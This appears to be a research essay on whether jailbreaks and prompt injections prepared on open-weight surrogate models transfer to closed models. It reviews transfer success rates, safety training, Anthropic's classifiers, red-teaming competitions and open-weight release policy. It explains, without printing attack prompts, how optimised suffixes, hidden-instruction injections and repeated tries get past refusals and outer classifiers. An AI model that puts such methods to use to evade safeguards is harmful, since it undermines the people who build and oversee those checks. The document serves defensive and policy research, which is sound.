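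Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, doubted that such suffixes transfer reliably. They repeated the search on the same surrogates, tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open-weight models, and measured how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers compared with the request alone. The average increase was zero on three models, one each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, whose safety training used feedback on preferred answers. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were much more vulnerable. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models.

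These open-weight models ran without the filters that a closed model's developer can add, so their resistance came from their training. Results on closed models are harder to interpret. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, but drew no firm conclusions from either result. OpenAI may have patched the models against these suffixes, and outsiders don't know what filters and hidden instructions it uses. More recent measurements have the same uncertainty.

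### Measurements from 2026

Suffixes of the 2023 kind now transfer to many closed models only rarely. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested Zou and colleagues' method on several models using the same procedure. A single attempt succeeded 98.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), suffixes prepared on Qwen3-8B succeeded 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, a new attack prepared on the same small model succeeded 64.0% of the time on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

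Four other studies also tried attacks from open-weight models on closed ones:

- Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied simulated AI agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and office chat. They prepared injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models.
- Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, compared optimised suffixes with a new attack that uses natural phrases.
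- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tried 169 prompts that combine ordinary wording with optimised tokens.
- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 conversational attacks that had fully succeeded on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

| Source | Attack | Judge | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection with optimised tokens | Program that checks what the agent did | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |
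| Qwen3-4B | Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% or 7.7% |
| Open-weight models | Optimised suffix | Automated two-stage check | GPT-4.1 | 31.3% |
| Open-weight models | Same | Same | GPT-5 | 0.0% |
| Open-weight models such as Vicuna | Natural phrases | Same | GPT-4.1 | 46.7% |
| Open-weight models such as Vicuna | Same | Same | GPT-5 | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Wording plus optimised tokens | Language model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
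| Qwen2.5-14B | Same | Same | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Conversation | Language model | Two Claude models | Averages of 16.2% and 6.2% |

Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, injections tailored to one task succeeded 1.9% of the time, and those meant to work on many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. The same injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. Hofer and colleagues conclude that these attacks are largely specific to a model family, and they cite a large red-teaming competition that found a similar barrier to transfer between open-weight and frontier models.

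Similarity may not fully explain the gap, because GPT-5 is also harder to attack directly. Hofer and colleagues ran a second attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an injection after seeing the target's response. This attack succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B but less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.

On GPT-5, the transferred attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in the main test. The direct attack did better, so practising on a surrogate gave the attacker no advantage here. The comparison isn't entirely fair to surrogates, because the two attacks used different methods and the direct one was also better on Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues also found that, on Qwen3-4B, a search that swapped tokens at random did about as well as one guided by the model's gradients. Having the weights still allowed unlimited private practice, but the gradient information seemed to add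 little.

Model family mattered less for the attacks that Wu and colleagues prepared on Qwen2.5-14B, which succeeded 41.9% of the time on a smaller Qwen2.5 model and 41.2% on a Llama model of similar size. Attacks that work partly through the meaning of the text may depend less on the details of one family than optimised tokens do. But the wording alone, before any optimisation, succeeded 18.8% of the time on the smaller Qwen model and 21.4% on the Llama model. Some of the success on closed models may also have come without any help from the surrogate.

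### Why the rates are hard to compare

The 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash use different definitions of success, so they don't show that one attack transferred almost five times as well as the other. Wu and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 0 to 1 and counted scores of at least 0.5 as successes. Hofer and colleagues counted an injection as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending a particular email.

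The choice of judge can change a result greatly. Hofer and colleagues guided their direct attack with a language model that judged success from the agent's first response, and later compared its verdicts with the program's. On GPT-5, the model missed no successful injections, but only 29.4% of those it predicted would succeed did. Its verdicts would have overstated the number of successes more than threefold.

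Some studies also leave out attacks that failed on the source model. Hofer and colleagues kept only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, and *ContextualJailbreak* kept only complete successes. Wu and colleagues instead counted all 169 prompts, including weak ones.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives harmful answers when it isn't attacked. In addition to the small closed models in their main test, Cui and colleagues tried their image jailbreak on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the requests with the attack and 24% without it. For Claude, the rate was 20% with the attack and 30% without it. The attack therefore hardly helped on GPT-5 and apparently hindered on Claude, although the figures with the attack alone would have suggested substantial transfer.

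Cui and colleagues attribute this failure to the closed models being much larger than the surrogate. *ContextualJailbreak* offers some support, because attacks prepared on smaller open-weight models transferred poorly to gpt-oss-120B. But larger models may also have had better safety training, and neither study separates the effect of size from that of training. If size is the reason, larger open-weight models should make better surrogates.

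Even results for the same model family can conflict. *AnchorRep* recorded success rates of up to 78% for transferred suffixes on a Starling model, while Meade and colleagues found no average increase on one version of Starling. The two studies used different surrogates and judges, and possibly different versions of the target. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single success rate doesn't show whether an attack works consistently or whether it transfers. They tested 13 attacks and five defences, and found that measuring such properties separately often contradicted conclusions based on the success rate alone.

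With closed models, it may not be clear which system produced an answer. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher published examples of an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said some of the outputs had not come from that model.

### Safety training

Safety training may explain why the success rate of suffixes fell from 31.3% on GPT-4.1 to zero on GPT-5, but Lian and colleagues suggest that a content filter may also have contributed. They reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own filter for harmful content. When they tried their own attack, GPT-5 often began to write a harmful answer, which the filter then blocked. Their 18.7% success rate therefore understates how often the attack worked on the model itself.

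There is better evidence that safety training can reduce jailbreaks without filters. Meade and colleagues' results for open-weight models are one example. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks in general and to prompt injections, but gives no rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

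These announcements cover newer models than the transfer studies, whose closed targets mostly date from 2025. But the announcements report resistance to jailbreaks of all kinds, so they do not show how well attacks prepared on open-weight models work. They also do not show that the newest closed models are secure. British government testers found a single approach that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

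Developers also learn from published attacks. OpenAI retests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and a developer could train a chatbot on attacks prepared with open-weight models, much as PubDef does for image classifiers. A method published in 2023 will therefore tend to become less effective even if models' underlying weaknesses remain. The newest methods better show what an attacker can do, and they often work much better than suffixes against the same target. Attacks that make a model misdescribe an image have lost even less of their effectiveness, and the one by Jia and colleagues still usually worked on closed models in August 2026.

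### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them recognise an attack. Hofer and colleagues tried their transferred injections on two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length. Injections tailored to one task succeeded 24.4% of the time on the ordinary version and 21.7% on the reasoning version. Injections meant to work on many tasks succeeded 29.6% of the time on the ordinary version and 22.3% on the reasoning version. The differences are modest, and the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

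Reasoning does not protect models from every transferred attack. The attack designed for reasoning models succeeded 64.0% of the time on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extended reasoning therefore probably explains at most a small part of the decline in suffix attacks.

### External safeguards

The clearest measurement of an external safeguard comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). These classifiers check users' messages and the model's responses for harmful content, and can block either. Anthropic focused on weapons of mass destruction. It started with a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed that permits a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, to train the classifiers.

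Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The success rate was 86% without them and 4.4% with them. The classifiers must account for the difference, since nothing else changed. This comes close to testing the safeguards premise, but the prompts used a mixture of known and new techniques instead of attacks prepared on open-weight surrogates.

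Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage replacement. A very simple classifier checks Claude's activations during every conversation. If it flags something suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the user's messages and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context.

| | First generation | Second generation |
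|---|---|---|
| What it checks | User's messages and model's answers, separately | Activations, then suspicious exchanges as a whole |
| Measured effect | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% refused |

The two measured effects are not comparable, because the first is the share of prepared prompts that worked, while the second comes from about 1,700 hours of human testing in which many attempts may have been unpromising. No tester found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the second system, defines this as one approach that gets the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

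A developer may drop a safeguard that makes its product slow, expensive or annoying. The second generation's figures suggest that computation is no longer much of an obstacle, but false alarms may still be. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so its classifiers block more harmless requests to catch more harmful ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity.

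Safeguards also block harmful requests much better on some subjects than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Transfer studies often use a broad mixture of harmful requests, so their average success rates may be a poor guide to how well attacks work on the few subjects that developers defend most heavily.

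### How the layers combine

Invented numbers can illustrate how external safeguards affect the forecast that transfer will grow. Suppose that 30% of the attacks prepared on a surrogate work on the closed model itself, and that 5% of those also get past the outer checks. The chance that an attack defeats the complete system is then:

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%

If convergence doubles the attacks' success rate against the model from 30% to 60%, their success rate against the complete system doubles from 1.5% to 3%. But if the developer then improves the outer checks so that only 1% get past them instead of 5%, the rate against the complete system falls to 0.6%, less than half of what it was at the start. Transfer to the complete system grows only if success against the model rises by a larger factor than the pass rate falls.

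| Work on the model | Of these, pass the outer checks | Success per try | At least one success in 100 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 78% |
| 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 95% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 45% |

The 5% pass rate is realistic for the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. If every prompt that succeeded with the classifiers would also have succeeded without them, the classifiers let through about 5.1% (4.4/86) of the otherwise successful prompts.

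The calculation needs the pass rate for attacks that already work on the model, which may differ from the rate for attacks in general. For example, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that effective jailbreaks make a request look less harmful in the model's activations, so a classifier that reads those activations might miss some of the attacks that the model fails to refuse. Anthropic argues that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than answers, and found that its activation classifier and its external classifier each catch things the other misses. Combining them should therefore help, even if their failures are not fully independent.

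### Repeated tries

The last column of the table is alarming, since even a system that stops 98.5% of attacks would probably fail at least once in 100 tries. The formula is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

It assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, an attack that has failed once on a particular request will often keep failing. In the extreme case, 1.5% of attacks always work and the rest never do, so repeating one attack 100 times is no better than trying it once.

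When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly, their successes were concentrated on a minority of vulnerable tasks. They prepared four injections for each task and tried each one six times. Injections meant to work on many tasks succeeded in 4.7% of tries. With 24 independent tries at that rate, about 68% of the tasks would have had at least one success, but only 30% did. Injections tailored to one task had almost the same average success rate (4.5%), but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the tasks.

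*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found a similar pattern for suffixes. More tries raised their success rate on GPT-4o only from 12.7% to 15%, whereas just two independent tries would have raised it to about 24%. Extra tries helped another attack more, raising its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 11.9% to 44%. An attacker can also switch methods or learn from each refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed.

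Testing attacks on a closed model also takes time, and the attacker may lose their account. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its first classifiers. The 339 participants who got Claude to answer at least one of the eight test questions together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A real attacker would have a harder task, because Anthropic automatically told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and did not change the classifiers during the week-long test. Normally, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix any weakness it found.

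Suppose that each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's only account closed. With a success rate of 1.5% per try, the chance of succeeding before the account closes is:

0.015 / (0.015 + 0.985 × 0.05) ≈ 0.23

The attacker now has a 23% chance of ever succeeding, whereas unlimited independent tries would make success nearly certain. At a success rate of 0.6%, the chance is 11%. Opening more accounts would raise these figures, which is one reason developers look for groups of accounts that act together.

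Practice on a surrogate is more valuable when each try risks the attacker's account. With a perfect surrogate, the attacker could submit only attacks that work on the closed model. If the outer checks let through 5% of tries, this would raise the success rate per try from 1.5% to 5%, and the chance of succeeding before losing the account from 23% to 51%. To do better, the attacker would also need a way to practise against the outer checks. If the developer cut the share let through to 1%, even a perfect surrogate would give the attacker only a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account.

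## What follows for releasing open weights

Attackers can already choose among thousands of open-weight models, and nobody can take those models out of circulation. A developer deciding whether to publish another needs to estimate how much it would add to the risk that closed models already face.

### Marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the marginal risk of a release as how much it raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The report noted a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge openness.

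Let *R*(*S*) be the expected harm from attacks on closed models when attackers can download the set *S* of open-weight models. If a developer publishes a new model *M*, then:

marginal surrogate risk of *M* = *R*(*S* with *M*) − *R*(*S*)

*R*(*S*) includes attacks that need no surrogate. Hofer and colleagues had more success attacking GPT-5 directly than using attacks prepared on an open-weight model. An attacker who could do either would choose the direct attack, so a slightly better surrogate would add nothing until its attacks worked better than the direct one.

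Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed marginal risk before publishing two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests for dangerous abilities and misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. However, none of the tests described in the paper measured whether attacks prepared on Inkling work on closed models.

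### Four kinds of release

The simplified gradient calculation for ensembles shows why some releases would matter more than others. Suppose attackers have ten public surrogates, whose gradients have a cosine of 0.5 with one another and 0.3 with a closed model's gradient. Attacking all ten together raises the cosine with the closed model's gradient to 0.3/√0.55, or about 0.40. If a perfectly aligned attack needs a step of 0.2, this one needs 0.49. The table shows the effect of adding one more model, using invented cosines. The last three rows give limits because the attacker can always use the new model alone.

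| New release | Its cosine with the closed model | Attacker's best cosine | Step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Another independent model | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| First open model near the frontier | 0.5 | at least 0.50 | at most 0.40 |
| Model trained on the closed model's answers | 0.6 | at least 0.60 | at most 0.33 |
| Open sibling of the closed model | 0.8 | at least 0.80 | at most 0.25 |

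Another independent model hardly helps an attacker who already has many. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that, for image classifiers, the attack success rate grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates. If each doubling of the ensemble adds 8 percentage points, the 65th surrogate adds less than 0.2 points. A model with an unusual design or unusual training data would probably add more, since ensembles benefit from variety.

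The first open-weight model near the frontier could let attackers develop attacks that they couldn't develop with older, less capable surrogates, such as those that depend on a long series of agent actions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. A second model of similar ability would help attackers less, because they would already have the first.

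Marginal risk therefore depends on the order of releases. A developer can truthfully say that its model adds little because a similar one is already public, and the next developer can say the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. In the example, ten releases that each raised the attacker's best cosine by 0.02 would together raise it from 0.40 to 0.60. Developers could catch the cumulative increase by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models that were public a year earlier.

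An open sibling of a closed model could add the most risk, because the two may share training data and refusal examples. The model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes an open-weight sibling that Meta distilled from its closed model Muse Spark. The business news site Verdict reports that Meta pretrained Muse Glimmer on a mix of data similar to Muse Spark's, using logit distillation. This method trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens, which reveal much more about the teacher than its written answers do. But even if the two models make similar predictions, they may refuse different requests, because refusals depend largely on later training.

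Closed safety filters can also have open-weight counterparts. Thinking Machines mentions gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of classifiers OpenAI fine-tuned from its open-weight gpt-oss models. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have also published filters. These help other developers protect their products, but an attacker could use them to practise getting past external safeguards, which an ordinary surrogate doesn't allow. How much this helps the attacker depends on how closely the published filters resemble the ones that closed developers run, and outsiders cannot check that.

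When a developer trains an open-weight model on a competitor's answers, most of the extra risk from releasing it falls on the competitor. The release might make attacks on that one closed model noticeably easier and leave the others unaffected, so an average over all closed models would hide the effect. The increase would be smaller if other public models had already been trained on that competitor's answers.

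### The capability gap

Someone who wants harmful help has little reason to jailbreak a closed model if an open-weight one can provide it. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is often cheap. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

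The wider the capability gap between open-weight and closed models, the more misusers gain from a successful jailbreak, but the worse the open-weight model probably is as a surrogate for preparing it. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how these two effects could combine. It assumes that attacks succeed half the time when there is no gap, and that the success rate falls by 4 percentage points for each month the surrogate is behind. The attacker's expected gain is the success rate multiplied by the gap, measured in months of AI progress. In the last column, the success rate never falls below 20%.

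| Gap | Success rate | Expected gain | Expected gain with a 20% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 months | 42% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 6 months | 26% | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 10 months | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 months | 2% | 0.24 | 2.40 |

Surrogates are most useful to attackers when the gap is moderate in the first case, but become more useful as the gap widens in the second. It is unclear which case is more realistic, because attacks prepared on small models have sometimes worked well on much more capable ones and sometimes transferred poorly.

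The gap between open and closed models also depends on the subject. In August 2025, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Someone seeking that knowledge to cause harm would have gained little from jailbreaking the closed model. Closed models were more attractive targets in cybersecurity, where open-weight models have been further behind.

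Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. One well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, but people without suitable hardware still need someone to host it. For them, a jailbroken chatbot in a web browser may remain the easier option even when the gap is small.

This trade-off does not apply to prompt injection. The attacker wants to control the victim's agent, so running an equally capable model themselves is no substitute. A narrower gap gives the attacker a better surrogate for a victim's closed model without weakening the motive to attack. If the victim uses an open-weight model, the attacker can practise on an exact copy.

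Injections can also be worthwhile to attackers at low success rates. If 10,000 agents read a page with hidden instructions and 1% obey, the attack succeeds 100 times. The injections that Hofer and colleagues transferred rarely worked on closed models, so the immediate danger from transferred injections seems limited. But if open-weight models catch up with closed ones, surrogates may matter less for jailbreaks and more for injections. The same reasoning applies to altered images that make an agent misread what it sees.

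### What reviews and rules cover

Writers on open-weight policy have paid little attention to surrogates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the risk briefly but does not estimate its size. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, and none is about attacks on other developers' models. Tse and colleagues also leave such attacks out of their list of risks. The closest item on their list is the spread of flaws from a few open-weight models to the many products that other companies build on them.

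These omissions may be reasonable if the risk is small, but they affect how strictly a release is likely to be examined. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This makes sense for direct misuse, which depends on what a model can do, but capability is a poor guide to surrogate risk. A small model like Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on consumer hardware, could qualify for the lighter measures while being the best available surrogate for its closed teacher.

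Tse and colleagues also describe the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They report that providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that significantly changes someone else's model can become its provider and take on these duties. Adversarial tests can show how easily a model breaks, but they don't show whether attacks prepared on it also work on other models unless the testers try them there.

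China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These rules can guide companies that build on a model, but an attacker working in private can ignore them.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Surrogate attacks have few obvious chokepoints. Researchers have prepared successful transfer attacks using models with four to eight billion parameters, which run on an ordinary high-end computer. Restricting access to large computing clusters would therefore do little to prevent such attacks, though it might slow the training of new open-weight models.

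### Restriction, openness and direct misuse

The recent dispute over open weights has focused on cybersecurity. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. About four months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report, reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this result, but the result fits the evidence that attacks that work on open-weight models often fail against closed systems.

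Supporters of restriction have a good case when a release would make harmful abilities much easier to obtain, because nobody can undo the release. Their case is weaker when it rests only on surrogate risk, because surrogates already exist and one more independent model usually adds little. Surrogate risk is a stronger argument against releasing an open sibling of a closed model, because the sibling could add much more and the developer controls both models.

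Openness also has supporters. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. It also reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for openness is preventing a concentration of power. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that control should not be left to a few closed developers (Baptista and Chen).

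Openness has also helped researchers understand the attacks. Thinking Machines argues that we know how shallow models' refusals are only because researchers could study open weights. Optimised suffixes and the refusal direction are examples of what researchers learned this way. Closed developers can use such findings to improve their models. Attackers can use them too, but a closed developer can update its model for every user at once. Defenders therefore benefit most with closed models and least with old open-weight copies that nobody updates.

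Restricted access can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders can therefore gain a great deal before a full release, but this finding doesn't show that selected organisations can replace the many smaller teams left out.

A third view is that direct misuse matters so much more than surrogate risk that surrogate risk should hardly affect release decisions. This is probably right for any harmful task that an open-weight model can do itself. Someone who removes the model's safeguards doesn't need an attack to transfer or have to get past account monitoring. The argument does not cover prompt injection or help that only closed models can give.

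People also disagree about how serious direct misuse is. Lambert had claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert largely stood by that claim but admitted to being nervous about it. If Lambert is right, jailbreaking a closed model for the same kind of help is also less dangerous, so the argument doesn't make surrogates a greater concern.

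The usual remedies for direct misuse may not reduce surrogate risk, and one could increase it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable defences. But an attacker could still use the model to practise getting past refusals. Teaching an open-weight model to refuse the same requests as closed models, for the same reasons, might make it a better surrogate, because a model that complies with everything gives an attacker nothing to practise on. This gives developers some reason to avoid copying another company's refusal examples, but not a good reason to omit safety training, which still deters casual misuse.

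### Options before a release

Developers can choose a middle course between keeping weights secret and publishing them immediately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, and Thinking Machines suggests starting with limited access through an interface, then allowing wider monitored access, and then perhaps opening the weights. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Z.ai later staged the release of GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

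During such a period, a developer could test how much the new model helps attackers. Testers would prepare attacks on the existing public models and on the new one, then try both sets on the same closed models. They would have to account for the extra attempts, which can raise the number of successes on their own. Suppose attacks from the existing models succeed on 40 of 1,000 harmful requests, and adding attacks from the new model raises the total to 52. If the same number of extra attacks from the existing models would have raised it to 47, the new model accounts for only five more successes, which could be chance.

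An open-weight developer that ran this test on a competitor's chatbot might lose its account, and the competitor's filters would make the results hard to interpret. An independent auditor with early access to the new weights and permission from closed developers could run the test better. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release. A low result would still apply only to the attack methods and closed models tested. The weights stay public as closed models change, so the test cannot show that a release will remain harmless.

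Notifying closed developers before a release would give them time to prepare. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders with responsible disclosure in computer security, where a program's maker learns of a flaw before the public does. A closed developer with an early copy could prepare attacks on it, then train its own model or filters against those that worked. But closed developers can do the same work after publication, so early access gives them only a head start. It also requires the open-weight developer to show an unreleased model to its competitors. A company that had trained on a competitor's answers without permission would have particular reason to refuse.

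Open siblings are the easiest case because one company owns both models and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Meta, for example, could develop attacks on Muse Glimmer and test them on Muse Spark with and without external safeguards. If many transferred, a company could train the open model on different refusal examples, strengthen the closed one, or delay the release until it had replaced the closed model. Delay would help only if the replacement was different enough that attacks didn't transfer to it too. A long delay would also deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model, perhaps with little benefit if competitors had already released similar ones.

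The company could instead publish the closed model itself. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta also planned an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Attackers would then not need a surrogate for that version, since they could work on the model directly. External safeguards would be the main remaining obstacle in any service that used it. Later closed versions of Muse Spark could also inherit its weaknesses.

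A developer could also release only part of a model. In what Casper and colleagues call split deployment, users run some layers on their own computers while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Every answer requires repeated communication between the two. An attacker could not calculate gradients through the missing layers without reconstructing or imitating them, and Casper and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand how difficult that would be for large models. They treat split deployment as a possible intermediate stage before full release, since users who depend on the developer's servers do not have an open-weight model in the usual sense.

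## What follows for red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The developer of a closed model can have testers work directly on it, or collect attacks that people prepared on other models and see which ones still work. Collected attacks take little effort to run and repeat on each new version. One that works reveals a real weakness that others could find with the same surrogate, but if it fails, the developer learns only that this particular attack fails.

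### A competition with 13 models

The security company Gray Swan ran a public prompt-injection competition with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

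The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could change one item that the agent would read, such as an email. To succeed, an injection had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without showing any sign of it in its reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually do worse.

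Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed each once on the 13 models and two others. Three of the models in the table below are closed and come from other developers, and Qwen3 VL is open-weight.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
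| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But differences in robustness would explain much of why attacks transfer more often from robust models to weak ones than the other way. Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 attacks on a weak model and a robust one, and 400 work on the weak model, 50 on the robust one and 40 on both. Those 40 are 80% of the attacks that beat the robust model but only 10% of those that beat the weak one.

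The size of the overlap is more informative. If success on the two models were independent, only 20 attacks (40% of 50) would have worked on both. The competition's results also show more overlap than chance would produce. The full collection worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, whereas the attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. This could mean that the models share a weakness, or that some attacks are well made and work on almost any model.

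The figures for Opus come from only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which would make transfer look more common. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and the organisers asked developers to switch off their external safeguards.

### Choosing a robust source

These results suggest that red-teamers should look for a source model that is robust as well as similar to the target, because a robust source filters out weak attacks. When a model obeys almost any injection, an attack's success on it is little evidence that the attack will work elsewhere.

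This filtering could save an attacker many tries on the target. About one attempt in 100 succeeded on Sonnet 4.5 during the competition. Someone using the attacks that had already beaten Opus would have succeeded at least 44% of the time, so they would have needed two or three tries on average. Finding each of those attacks took about 200 attempts on Opus, but Opus is a closed model, so Anthropic could have seen those attempts. On an equally robust open-weight model, the failed attempts would have been private.

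A robust open-weight model might therefore be the most informative surrogate, as robust image classifiers sometimes are for attacks on other classifiers. The competition could not test this, because its four open-weight models were generally less robust than the leading closed ones. The open-weight models included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection.

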